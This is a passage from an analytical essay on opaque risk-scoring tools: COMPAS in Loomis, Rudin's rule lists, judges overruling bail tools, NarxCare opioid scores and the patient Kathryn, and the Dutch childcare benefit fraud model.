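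Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the Supreme Court's result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "was a significant problem" and that the court had nevertheless refused to let Northpointe submit a brief. She wanted sentencing judges to put the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

A judge could reasonably use a score without seeing the full formula. A list of the facts that go into the score would keep the judge from counting the same fact twice, and a local test would show how often people with each score reoffend. The third warning was that Wisconsin had no such test. The court could have required one before allowing COMPAS to be used, without making Northpointe reveal how it weighted the facts.

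### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions call for an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. She thinks courts should not have to work around a hidden formula, and she mainly objects to keeping a black-box model and building a second model to explain it.

Rudin argues that such a post-hoc explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, people could use the explanation and discard the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box for 90% of people is wrong about the other 10%, and a reader cannot tell which group they are in. Even an explanation that matches every output may not be faithful, since it can produce the same outputs from different facts.

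Her example is the best-known criticism of COMPAS. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. They also fitted their own formula to the scores and found that race helped to predict them, even after allowing for age and criminal history. They concluded that COMPAS was racially biased. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, partly reconstructed COMPAS from Florida data. They found that the score falls with age along a curve, not in the straight line ProPublica had assumed. Once they allowed for the curve, the scores did not necessarily depend on race.

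Northpointe's guide for practitioners gave an equation in which the score changes linearly with age. When Rudin and colleagues pointed out the mismatch, the company replied that the equation was an informal description. Secrecy therefore hurt Northpointe too, because critics had to guess at the formula and the company could not refute them without revealing it. The difference in error rates does not depend on that dispute. Rudin and colleagues showed that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

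Rudin argues that black-box models, usually defended as more accurate, often predict no better than interpretable ones when the data consist of a modest number of meaningful facts, such as age and number of arrests. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Her team gained much more from using interpretable models, which let them find and fix mistakes in the data. She accepts that interpretability is harder to achieve, and even to define, for images.

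### A rule list as accurate as COMPAS

For reoffending, Rudin offered a model that fits in four lines:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

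A program called CORELS produced this list from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

error rate + λ × number of rules,

where λ is a penalty for length. With λ at 0.005, a further rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 0.5% of the predictions. The program can prove that no other list built from the same conditions does better on the data it learned from, and for Broward County this took it less than a minute.

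*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares rule lists with COMPAS on ten test sets of people whose records were not used to build the lists. On average, the lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. Results varied by almost two percentage points between test sets, so the difference is too small to show that either is more accurate.

The comparison is slightly unfair to COMPAS because it reduces ten grades of risk to a yes or a no, and a judge might have used the finer grades. Still, both methods were wrong for about one person in three, far short of the 90% accuracy that made the case for deferring to the earlier hypothetical machine so strong.

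The list is also obviously flawed, because it predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one who has never been in trouble before. A defence lawyer could see this at once and tell the judge that the prediction rests only on age and sex. Loomis's lawyer knew that COMPAS took account of sex but could not find out how. Had the court used the rule list instead, he could have seen that sex matters only between the ages of 18 and 20. Rudin and colleagues, who print a version with slightly different age bands, say they do not recommend using the list but value it because people can criticise it.

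The lists were readable but still unfair because, like COMPAS, they had a much higher rate of false alarms for Black defendants than for white ones.

Short models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. Rudin writes that typing errors in COMPAS forms are common and sometimes determine who gets bail. If a form has 130 entries and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms contain at least one error. The company behind COMPAS, equivant, objects in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items people attribute to the risk score measure needs and are not used to predict risk. Rudin and colleagues accept that the score for violent reoffending uses at most 26 of them. With 26 entries the share of faulty forms drops to 23%, and with the three facts in the rule list it drops to 3%. The correction helps the company's case, but outsiders would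 not have made the mistake if the formula had been public.

### What the secrecy protects

COMPAS is opaque because its owner, Northpointe, keeps it secret. According to Rudin, its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if published, and Northpointe itself has described it as a standard statistical formula with a small number of inputs. Publishing the formula would therefore let people see how COMPAS calculates its scores.

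The company's most obvious interest in secrecy is financial, since a court that could copy a simple formula would have no reason to pay for a licence. That interest is legitimate, but there are other ways to protect it. By 2020 Northpointe was trying to patent its model, which would make the formula public and still stop competitors from selling it. Rudin suggests that public bodies could pay a lump sum for a model and then release it. She also proposes banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require sellers to report how accurate an interpretable alternative is, so that courts could at least see how much accuracy, if any, the secret model adds.

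Northpointe also says that every agency using its tools has full access to the variables and the scoring. Rudin and colleagues point out that the agency is not the person whose liberty is at stake.

Another defence of secrecy is that people would game a published formula. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should reward only real improvement. Defendants also cannot change their age or their past convictions. They can lie in an interview, though, and would lie more effectively if they knew which answers counted. Secrecy has some value for the interview part of COMPAS, but an agency could get the same protection by using only facts it can verify.

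Later evidence on accuracy mostly supports Rudin. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on risk tools in criminal justice and find mixed evidence on whether machine learning beats older, simpler methods. They suggest that the usual predictors, such as age and criminal history, are too few and too simple for complex methods to predict much better.

### Whether judges defer

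In studies, judges have often ignored risk scores, although critics of *Loomis* feared they would follow them too readily. In the first randomised trial of a risk tool in a working court, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time. This figure doesn't measure deference, because a judge may agree with a recommendation for independent reasons. These judges wrongly detained and wrongly released people at rates that did not differ significantly from those of judges who saw no recommendation.

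Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this trial and other studies that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that nothing so far suggests over-reliance. In Virginia, the recommendations' influence declined over time. Their review covers few tools, nearly all of them American, and many of the older studies are weak.

A 2018 brief from the American Constitution Society found that reforms built on risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that some judges followed the tools' recommendations far more closely than others. The philosopher Dasha Pruss studied judges' resistance to a sentencing tool in Pennsylvania. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the judges' organisations strongly shaped that resistance, so personal trust or distrust of algorithms explains only part of it.

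### What happens when judges overrule the tool

Judges' independence is valuable if they overrule a tool because they have relevant information it lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this on 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The tool was not secret, since judges were trained in its scoring and each report listed the facts behind the recommendation. The judges overruled 12% of recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of recommendations to detain one.

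It is hard to measure whether the judges or the tool made better decisions, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, and some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their cases show roughly how all defendants below that score would behave if released. The researchers used these cases to estimate how many defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the tool alone had chosen whom to release. They compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate, so that no judge looked worse merely for being lenient.

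About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overruled it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random when to overrule it. Overall, the judges' decisions raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

The two groups overruled the tool about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used information the tool did not have. In a survey, the better judges put more emphasis on mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges put more emphasis on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, and they jailed more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

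These results are a problem for the total evidence view. Under Lange's fourth condition, people may overrule a machine when they have independent reasons that it probably did not consider. Every judge in this court had such information, and most of them used it badly. A typical judge would have done better by following the tool but could not have known this, because a court never learns what the people it jails would have done if released. The city also cannot simply limit the power to overrule to the best 10% of judges. The researchers can estimate how many good judges there are, but their figures for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably.

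The result can't be generalised to every tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in the randomised trial, the tool's recommendations alone produced more errors than the judges did. The judges in the mid-Atlantic study also worked under unusual conditions. They generally decided from the written report before speaking to the defendant or either lawyer, and hearings took less than five minutes, so a defendant's own account had little chance to affect the decision, with or without an algorithm. Judges who listened longer might add more useful information.

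A bail judge in that city may consider only the risk of missed hearings and new arrests, which is what the tool predicts. The judge sentencing Loomis also had to decide what punishment Loomis deserved, which no prediction can determine.

### Recommendations as cover against blame

A recommendation can change a judge's decision without changing what the judge believes about the defendant. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) separated the effect of a recommendation from the effect of risk information in Kentucky. Officials there scored defendants from 0 to 24 on a twelve-question checklist and told judges by telephone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not demand money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk. The checklist stayed the same, so a judge who already knew the risk level learned nothing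 new about the defendant from the recommendation.

Among about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%. Decisions about high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation, hardly changed.

Albright also compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk, at scores of 13 and 14. Falling just below the line raised the chance of avoiding money bail by 6.5 percentage points before the law and by 12.7 points after it. The difference of 6.2 points is an increase of about 40% on the 16% rate at which defendants just above the line avoided money bail. Part of the change came from judges who had not asked for the risk level until the law required it. Albright estimates that judges had used the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law, and that the recommendation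 itself had an effect of 30% to 40% for these borderline defendants.

This can be consistent with the finding that judges pay little attention to risk tools, because a large change from a low level can still leave most people unaffected. Even after the law, judges demanded money bail in roughly half of the cases where it recommended otherwise.

Albright's explanation is blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, whereas nobody can show that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. In Albright's model, a judge demands bail when

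chance of misconduct × cost of blame > chance of detention × cost of detention.

Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, and the blame for it would be a loss of 10 units to the judge. The left side is then 2. If money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, and that would be a loss of 3 units to the judge, the right side is 1.5, so the judge demands bail. Suppose the legislature then recommends release, and a judge who follows the recommendation can cite it if misconduct occurs. If this reduces the loss from blame to 6 units, the left side falls to 1.2 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the judge still estimates the risk at 20%.

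The Kentucky data fit this model, but they also fit some others. Judges may have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes. Some may not have bothered to overrule the recommendation because doing so meant giving a reason, even though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. The recommendation could even have changed judges' beliefs about risk, since "moderate" is vague and a judge might have inferred that moderate risks were smaller than they sounded.

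Albright partly addresses the last possibility. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points among people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors at all. Judges could tell that these people were low risk without the law, so new information is unlikely to explain the whole effect. This result does not distinguish fear of blame from respect for the legislature or from convenience.

The direct evidence on blame is anecdotal. Judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail committed a killing, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail had not matched the risk assessment. A school therapist said of an algorithm that flags people as high risk, "and you're just going to let them go?" These cases suggest that officials who release someone are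 less likely to be blamed if the tool recommended release, and more likely if it rated the person high risk. The risk of blame doesn't always deter judges, since the mid-Atlantic judges released more than half of the people their tool recommended detaining.

Immigration officers seem to respond more strongly than judges to software recommendations. Albright cites Hausman's 2024 study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which found that release rates fell by 50% after the agency's software stopped recommending release. The agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so Hausman could not isolate the effect of the recommendation. A stronger response would not be surprising, because the officers work for the agency that sets the recommendations, and judges do not.

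Whether such cover is harmful depends on who takes over the blame. In Kentucky it was the legislature, which had published its policy and had to face voters. In Camner McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), Albright says that lawmakers may now share the blame when a judge's lenient decision goes wrong. With COMPAS, the blame would pass to a company that, as Rudin notes, suffers nothing when a mistaken score keeps someone in prison too long. The *Loomis* ruling guards against this by requiring judges to give their own reasons, which keeps an identifiable person answerable for the sentence. But how well the requirement works depends on how willing appeal courts are to test those reasons, and in Loomis's case the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the judge's own account that the score had not been decisive.

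## NarxCare, an opioid risk score set against the patient's word

NarxCare is software that doctors and pharmacists in the United States use to review a patient's prescriptions for opioids, sedatives and other controlled drugs. It reduces the record to a few three-digit scores. Like a judge using a COMPAS score, a doctor using NarxCare is trying to predict what someone will do, but the doctor is often also deciding whether to believe a patient who reports pain, which nobody else can observe.

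### What the scores measure

American states keep databases, called prescription drug monitoring programs, in which pharmacies record which controlled drugs they dispense and to whom. According to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*, the company (formerly Appriss) runs these databases for more than 40 states and territories, and more than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy chains use NarxCare. State law often requires doctors to check the database before prescribing. Many record systems show NarxCare's scores at the top of the patient's file or beside the vital signs, and the company encourages doctors to look at them early in a visit.

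Three of the scores, called Narx Scores, compare the patient's narcotics, sedatives and stimulants with those of other people in the state's database. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) works through an example for narcotics. The program counts prescribers, pharmacies, doses and overlapping prescriptions over four periods, the longest of them two years, and converts each count to a rank between 0 and 99. Averaged over the periods, the example patient's ranks are 77 for prescribers, 61 for pharmacies, 84 for opioid dose, 0 for sedative dose and 57 for overlaps. The program then weights them:

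(77 × 1 + 61 × 1 + 84 × 3 + 0 × 1 + 57 × 2) / 8 = 63.

The patient has two active narcotic prescriptions, so the program puts a 2 on the end and displays 632.

The Overdose Risk Score comes from a statistical model that the company fitted to the records of more than 5,000 people in a Midwestern state who had died of an accidental overdose and about 500,000 who had not. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024) lists the ten inputs of the newer version. A history of medication for opioid addiction has the largest weight, 30%. Prescriptions that the company classes as high-risk account for 19%, and being male for 16%. In one of the manual's examples, a 56-year-old man with a single testosterone prescription scores 320 because of his age and sex.

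### The case of Kathryn

In July 2020, a 32-year-old psychology student in Michigan went to hospital in severe pain from endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it. WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) calls her by her middle name, Kathryn. She had managed the disease for years, partly with opioid tablets. The hospital admitted her and gave her opioids through a drip.

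On the fourth day, a staff member told Kathryn that she would get no more opioids, mentioned the high scores in her chart and said "you need help that is not pain-related". The hospital discharged her while she was still in pain. About two weeks later, her gynaecologist dropped her as a patient, citing "a report from the NarxCare database".

Kathryn had never misused drugs. She took a benzodiazepine, a sedative, for post-traumatic stress, and combining it with opioids is a known risk factor for overdose. But the only other doctor she saw was her psychiatrist. After reading other patients' stories online, she found a likely explanation. Vets had prescribed opioids, benzodiazepines and barbiturates for her two rescue dogs, and an animal's prescriptions go under its owner's name. Appriss told WIRED that pets' prescriptions very rarely raise a score. Nobody has established which score alarmed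 the hospital, or how much the dogs' prescriptions contributed to it.

### Two kinds of epistemic injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term epistemic injustice for wrongs done to people as knowers. A listener commits testimonial injustice by believing a speaker less than she deserves because of a prejudice about the kind of person she is. People suffer hermeneutical injustice when they lack the shared concepts or information to understand what is happening to them or explain it to others. Before doctors recognised postpartum depression, for example, many women who had it thought they were failing as mothers and felt ashamed.

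Giorgia Pozzi, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues that NarxCare causes both. *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (Pozzi, 2023) sets out the argument about testimony, starting with how doctors learn about pain. An X-ray can confirm a broken bone, but with chronic pain the doctor may have little evidence except the patient's report. The doctor therefore looks for signs of honesty, which Fricker calls markers of trustworthiness. Pozzi argues that doctors now treat the score as such a marker, although it rests on correlations across a population and may have nothing to do with the particular patient. Kathryn knew she did not misuse drugs, but her knowledge could not change the hospital's decision.

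For hermeneutical injustice, Pozzi (2023), in *Automated opioid risk scores*, sets three conditions:

1. The system has an unwarranted privilege in fixing what a concept means. A high score comes to stand for addiction, even where it departs from the medical definition, and doctors cannot feed corrections back.
2. This makes it harder for patients and doctors to understand the decision and talk about it.
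3. The result disadvantages people who already have little say, such as patients and minorities.

Pozzi's name for the first two together is "automated hermeneutical appropriation".

The second charge fits Kathryn less well than the first. She had the concept of addiction and knew that it did not apply to her. She did not know that a score existed, which the hospital could have told her in a sentence. Silvia Milano and Carina Prunkl, in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, describe a problem closer to hers. When a system profiles people individually, each person sees only their own case and cannot compare it with anyone else's, so they may never develop a shared understanding of what is being done to them. Kathryn was bewildered until she found pain patients comparing experiences on Twitter. She then understood her situation reasonably well, but she still couldn't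 get treatment.

*Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies* (Symons and Alvarado, 2022) traces both injustices to opacity and the lack of any way to correct a mistake. Symons and Alvarado hold that the harm is separate from any loss of goods and can happen to anyone in a subordinate position, including university staff. On their account, the hospital could have wronged Kathryn by dismissing what she said even if it had kept treating her pain.

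Some of Pozzi's factual premises are doubtful. Pozzi, drawing on the law professor Jennifer Oliva, lists sexual trauma, criminal history and travel distance among the inputs, and concludes that women and minorities will get higher scores. Bamboo Health says that NarxCare has never contained criminal, medical or sexual assault records. The company is largely to blame for the confusion, because its marketing had advertised such data and it told WIRED only later that no state had chosen to add them. In the newer version of the Overdose Risk Score, women score lower than men with the same prescriptions. The concern about seriously ill people is better founded, because they tend to need several doctors and pharmacies. WIRED cites a study in which 20% of the patients most likely to be flagged for "doctor shopping" had cancer.

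### How well the scores predict

Pozzi accepts that a doctor may discount a patient's word for a valid reason, so it matters a great deal whether a high score is good evidence.

The older version of the Overdose Risk Score, still in general use in 2023, was a poor predictor of fatal overdose. When Bamboo Health tested it in a second state, it flagged 63% of the people who had died of an overdose and 59% of those who had not. The company points out that illegal opioids, which the databases do not record, had by then become a much larger cause of death.

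For the newer version, the company reports a precision (the share of flagged patients who had died) of 73% in the second state, but that figure fits only a sample in which half the people had died. The actual data contained about 400 deaths and 32,000 survivors. At the reported error rates, the model would flag 300 of the dead and about 8,600 survivors, so roughly 3% of flagged patients would have died. The same base-rate problem arose with Horizon's shortfalls.

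The results by score are worse still. These percentages come from the counts in Bamboo Health's manual:

| Overdose Risk Score | Share who had died, original state | Share who had died, second state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 000–199 | 0.06% | 0.4% |
| 200–299 | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| 300–399 | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| 400–499 | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| 500–999 | 12.4% | 1.7% |

Both samples had about one death per hundred people, so their percentages are comparable, though they are not an ordinary patient's risk. In the original state, a high score was a serious warning. In the second, patients scoring above 500 had died hardly more often than patients scoring 250. The second sample is small, with only about 30 deaths in the top group, but it is the better test because the company did not build the model from it. The table is also hard to reconcile with the company's summary figures. Identifying 75% of the patients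 who died would require a cut-off of about 300, which would also flag 64% of the survivors, while the summary figures imply 27%.

In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, outside researchers (Wang, Stofer and colleagues, 2026) tried to rebuild the older version from its published description, using California's prescription database and a set of insurance claims. Their models' precision, the share of flagged patients who had the outcome, was between 1% and 32%, against the company's 75%. The researchers suggest that undisclosed inputs or processing may explain the gap. But the company's figure assumes a sample in which half the people had died. With the same error rates, precision would be about 3% if one patient in a hundred had the outcome, as in the California data, and about 27% if one in nine did, as in the claims. The rebuilt models therefore did roughly as well as the company's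 figures would predict. They are not a direct test of the score, though, because they predicted addiction treatment and opioid-related diagnoses instead of deaths.

Some evidence supports NarxCare's scores. A peer-reviewed study funded by the US National Institutes of Health found the Narcotic Score useful for initial screening, and Bamboo Health (2022) quotes the study's researcher, Gerald Cochran, saying so. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* counts three public studies of the Overdose Risk Score, all on small groups in Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. They found the score somewhat predictive and about as good as simpler lists of warning signs. Nobody had tested whether using it improved patients' health.

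Even an accurate prediction of addiction would not settle whether to withhold an opioid from a patient. Angela Kilby, an economist, built a model similar to NarxCare's from insurance records and found that only 11% of people in its top 1% of risk had an addiction diagnosis. She told WIRED that a high risk rating did not correlate with how much a patient would benefit from not getting the drug. Among patients on long-term opioids, stopping the prescription without effective alternative care is associated with nearly three times the risk of overdose death.

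Opioid risk scores can also miss patients at risk. A rival score from Epic, which makes hospital record software, flagged only 185 of 2,362 patients who later overdosed or were diagnosed with addiction, according to Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’*.

### Who wronged Kathryn

NarxCare has no beliefs and never received Kathryn's account, so it could not have been prejudiced against her or discounted what she said. On Fricker's definition, only a person could have done that. Pozzi replies that the injustice becomes structural when institutions exclude someone's testimony without anyone having to decide to. Doctors must often consult the database, and they can lose their licences if the authorities label them overprescribers.

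The pressure is real, but it doesn't make a high score evidence that a patient is lying. Narx Scores summarise which medicines pharmacies dispensed. A woman with severe endometriosis and a woman pretending to have it might both fill many opioid prescriptions, so prescriptions alone do little to tell them apart. The hospital employee, not the software, inferred from the scores that Kathryn's problem was not pain, and this was a bad inference. The hospital shares the blame if it let staff make such inferences without asking the patient about her prescriptions.

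A doctor might fully believe a patient and still refuse to prescribe because the score would look bad in an investigation, much as Kentucky's judges may have followed recommendations to avoid blame. Sarah Wakeman, an addiction specialist at Massachusetts General Hospital, told WIRED that prescribers are "very fearful of being called out". Testimonial injustice does not explain such a refusal, since the patient is denied her medicine even though she is believed. The gynaecologist's letter is consistent with either disbelief or fear of blame.

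Pozzi also claims that looking past the score is not up to a single doctor, but the experience of Ryan Ward, a recovery advocate in Florida, suggests otherwise. Ward takes buprenorphine, an opioid used to treat addiction that can halve the death rate. In 2018 six pharmacies turned him away. At a seventh, the pharmacist saw his very high Overdose Risk Score but filled the prescription anyway, reasoning that it made no sense to refuse him a drug that prevents overdoses. But Ward had first shown her his LinkedIn page. He had needed his job as evidence of his trustworthiness to set against the score, and many patients have nothing similar to show.

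### Disbelief before the score

Pain patients had trouble being believed long before NarxCare. Pozzi cites research showing that people often underestimate women's pain and that doctors undertreat Black patients partly because of false beliefs about how much pain they can bear.

In 2017 Beverly Schechtman was in hospital with kidney stones and told a doctor, when he pressed her, that she had been sexually abused as a child. By her account, he then refused her intravenous pain relief because abuse raises the risk of addiction, a decision that required no NarxCare score. He accepted what she said about the abuse and used it against her, but ignored that she had taken opioids on and off for some 20 years without becoming addicted. The Opioid Risk Tool, a questionnaire older than NarxCare, also counted sexual abuse as a risk factor, but only for women.

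Pozzi's own evidence about doctors supports the same conclusion. It comes from interviews, published in 2014 and 2016, about prescription databases in general. One doctor kept the database report secret from patients, calling it "a cat and mouse thing". Another would leave the room to fetch the report and then confront patients who seemed to be lying. A plain list of prescriptions can evidently damage trust even without a hidden algorithm.

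It is therefore hard to say how much disbelief the score adds. Measuring that would require comparing how doctors treat similar patients with and without the score, and no such study seems to exist. Pozzi's best point is about scale, since another doctor may correct one doctor's prejudice, but a patient who goes to another pharmacy faces the same score, as Ward did.

### Whether a published formula would have helped

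Kathryn had no access to the formula in 2020. Bamboo Health has since published the Narx Score calculation and the approximate weights in the Overdose Risk Score, so she could now roughly estimate how much the dogs' prescriptions affected her scores. In the manual's example tables, going from two prescribers to four raises the Narcotic Score by only about two points out of 99. The number of prescribers has just an eighth of the weight, and large doses would raise the score more.

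This would have given Kathryn a better argument, but it would not have made her more credible to someone who already thought she was addicted. The list of prescriptions, which doctors can open from the same screen as the scores, would have been more useful. It names each prescriber, so staff who asked about an unfamiliar name could have learned it belonged to a vet. Some states require NarxCare to mark animals' prescriptions with a paw print or similar icon, though the prescriptions can apparently still affect the owner's score.

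The correction procedure would not have helped her either. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® and Patients* explains that a doctor cannot correct a score, and that patients who find wrong data should contact the state. But Kathryn's data were probably right. The vets had prescribed the drugs, and the pharmacies had recorded them under her name as usual. The mistake was treating them as her own medicines, and the procedure makes nobody responsible for fixing that.

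### The maker's reply and the regulator

Bamboo Health routinely replies that nobody should use its scores as the "sole justification" for giving or refusing medicine. A hospital that discharges a patient because of a score is ignoring these instructions. But the word "sole" still allows a score to tip the decision, as the *Loomis* ruling did for COMPAS. The company has also promoted NarxCare's effect on prescribing. At a webinar, its manager of data science presented figures showing that the software had sped up the decline in opioid prescribing in six states by about 10%. When asked about the effects on patients' lives, she said the company was still looking for data.

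The company now also says that the Overdose Risk Score does not predict whether a patient will die of an overdose. Appriss Health's *About NarxCare*, an older leaflet, told patients that the score corresponded to their risk of an unintentional overdose. If the newer statement is right, it is unclear what a doctor can learn from the score that is not already in the list of prescriptions.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not settled whether NarxCare is a medical device. In 2023 the Center for U.S. Policy, an advocacy group, asked the agency to declare NarxCare a misbranded device and take it off the market (Axios, *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device*, 2023). The FDA rejected the petition that July because it fell outside the scope of the petition process, according to Anson's *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market*.

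American law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Wang and colleagues note that, under the FDA's guidance, software that produces a risk score for a disease is a device. Yet when their paper appeared in February 2026, NarxCare was still in use without the review that the FDA requires before many devices go on sale. In such a review, the FDA could require Bamboo Health to explain why its score performed so much worse in the second state, and to show that patients are better off when doctors use it.

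## Dutch fraud models and the power to mark people as suspects

In 2013 the Dutch tax service began using a statistical model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff would check by hand. The officials who reviewed these claims could not see what had made a family look risky, whereas Kathryn's doctors could open the list of prescriptions behind her scores. Over about six years the tax service wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and in January 2021 the government resigned over the scandal.

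### How the model chose families to check

The Netherlands refunds part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study. The poorest families get back up to 96%, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The tax service pays in advance and settles the amount later, so parents can owe money without having done anything wrong. Paying in advance also makes the scheme easy to cheat. In one notorious case, a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with some cash. The benefits division had been putting more effort into fighting fraud since 2011, and this case added to the pressure to do so.

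*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how the model worked. Staff trained it on examples of correct and incorrect claims. The more a new claim resembled the incorrect ones, the closer its score came to 1, the maximum. The model used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery, and a scorecard gave points for each. Every month the model scored all the claims, and officials checked the 100 with the highest scores.

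One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The head of the benefits division told the regulator that not being Dutch raised the estimated risk, but never enough to produce a high score on its own. The regulator found records of the indicator from March 2016, and the tax service said it had used the indicator since 2013. The service dropped it in October 2018 because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors.

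Citizenship has some bearing on a claim, because foreigners qualify only if they live in the country lawfully, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. The regulator concluded that the tax service could have done its job with less intrusive data, and that the indicator was both unlawful and discriminatory. The government told Amnesty International that taking account of citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rightly answered that a model that scores people on whether they are Dutch is scoring them on nationality, even if it treats all foreigners alike.

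The tax service admitted to the regulator that the official handling a case did not know why the system had selected it. Without that information, the official could not discount a score to which citizenship had contributed. An official who knew only that the claim was among the month's 100 riskiest in the country had good reason to keep looking until they found something wrong.

### From a flag to a demand for repayment

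A flag could hold up the payment, and the tax service would usually ask the parent for documents. Amnesty International, drawing largely on the Tweede Kamer's parliamentary inquiry *Ongekend onrecht* (2020) ("Unprecedented injustice"), reports that parents who asked which document was missing or which figure was wrong often got no answer. It also says the official could label parents as fraudsters however small the error. If a parent had not signed the childcare contract, or had paid their own share of the fees late, the tax service could reclaim everything it had paid and stop future benefits.

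A hypothetical family with childcare bills of €1,000 a month and a 96% refund would pay €480 a year itself. If it paid some of that late, it could have to return the entire €11,520 refund. Poorer families generally owed more because they had received more. Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, a mother whom van Nispen (2024) quoted in a speech on a later inquiry, received a letter demanding €125,000.

The tax service automatically added a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", if a parent marked as a fraudster owed more than €3,000 in total or had received more than €10,000 in a year. Nobody checked whether this was true. The label barred the parent from repaying in instalments. The tax service used the €3,000 threshold only to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly.

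The tax service also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself. Under such a target, money wrongly taken from an honest parent counts as much as money recovered from a thief. Lee-Stronach's *Liberalism and Automated Injustice* gives a similar example of a welfare department that tries to recover as much overpaid money as possible. The department's rule is unjust before anyone chooses an algorithm, because it gives no weight to false accusations.

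### How much of the harm came from the model

*The Limits of Ethical AI*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, says that an algorithm played "a leading role" in the scandal. This is doubtful because, at 100 claims a month, the model would have selected about 7,200 in six years, while an estimated 35,000 parents, or nearly that many, were falsely accused over such a period. Even if every selected claim had led to a false accusation, the model would account for only about a fifth of the false accusations. Amnesty International itself calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

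Officials also selected people by hand. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The alert concerned at most 2.5% of this group, and the rest came under suspicion because of their nationality. Selecting them required only a database search, and the regulator found that such searches were discriminatory too.

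Outsiders struggled to find any of this out. In July 2017 the tax service told the regulator that it did not use nationality to single out applicants for extra checks. The head of the benefits division admitted in April 2019 that this answer had been incomplete.

The state eventually promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused, and by June 2021 about 42,000 people had come forward. Computable reported that the regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the use of nationality data. In 2024 a second inquiry, the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), concluded that all three branches of government, including the courts, had been blind to the unjust treatment of citizens. *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), an official report by the Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, describes lasting harm to the relationships between parents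 and the children whom the authorities took from affected families.

### The SyRI judgment

In February 2020, before either inquiry, a court struck down the law behind another Dutch fraud detection system, System Risk Indication (SyRI). SyRI combined residents' data from bodies such as municipalities, the tax service and benefit agencies. One of its forerunners had compared benefit recipients' water consumption with the living arrangements they declared. SyRI gave points for each sign of risk. If a person's total passed a cut-off and an analyst agreed, the social affairs minister could issue a "risk report", which marked the person as worth investigating. The report could stay on a register for two years, and the law did not require anyone to tell the person.

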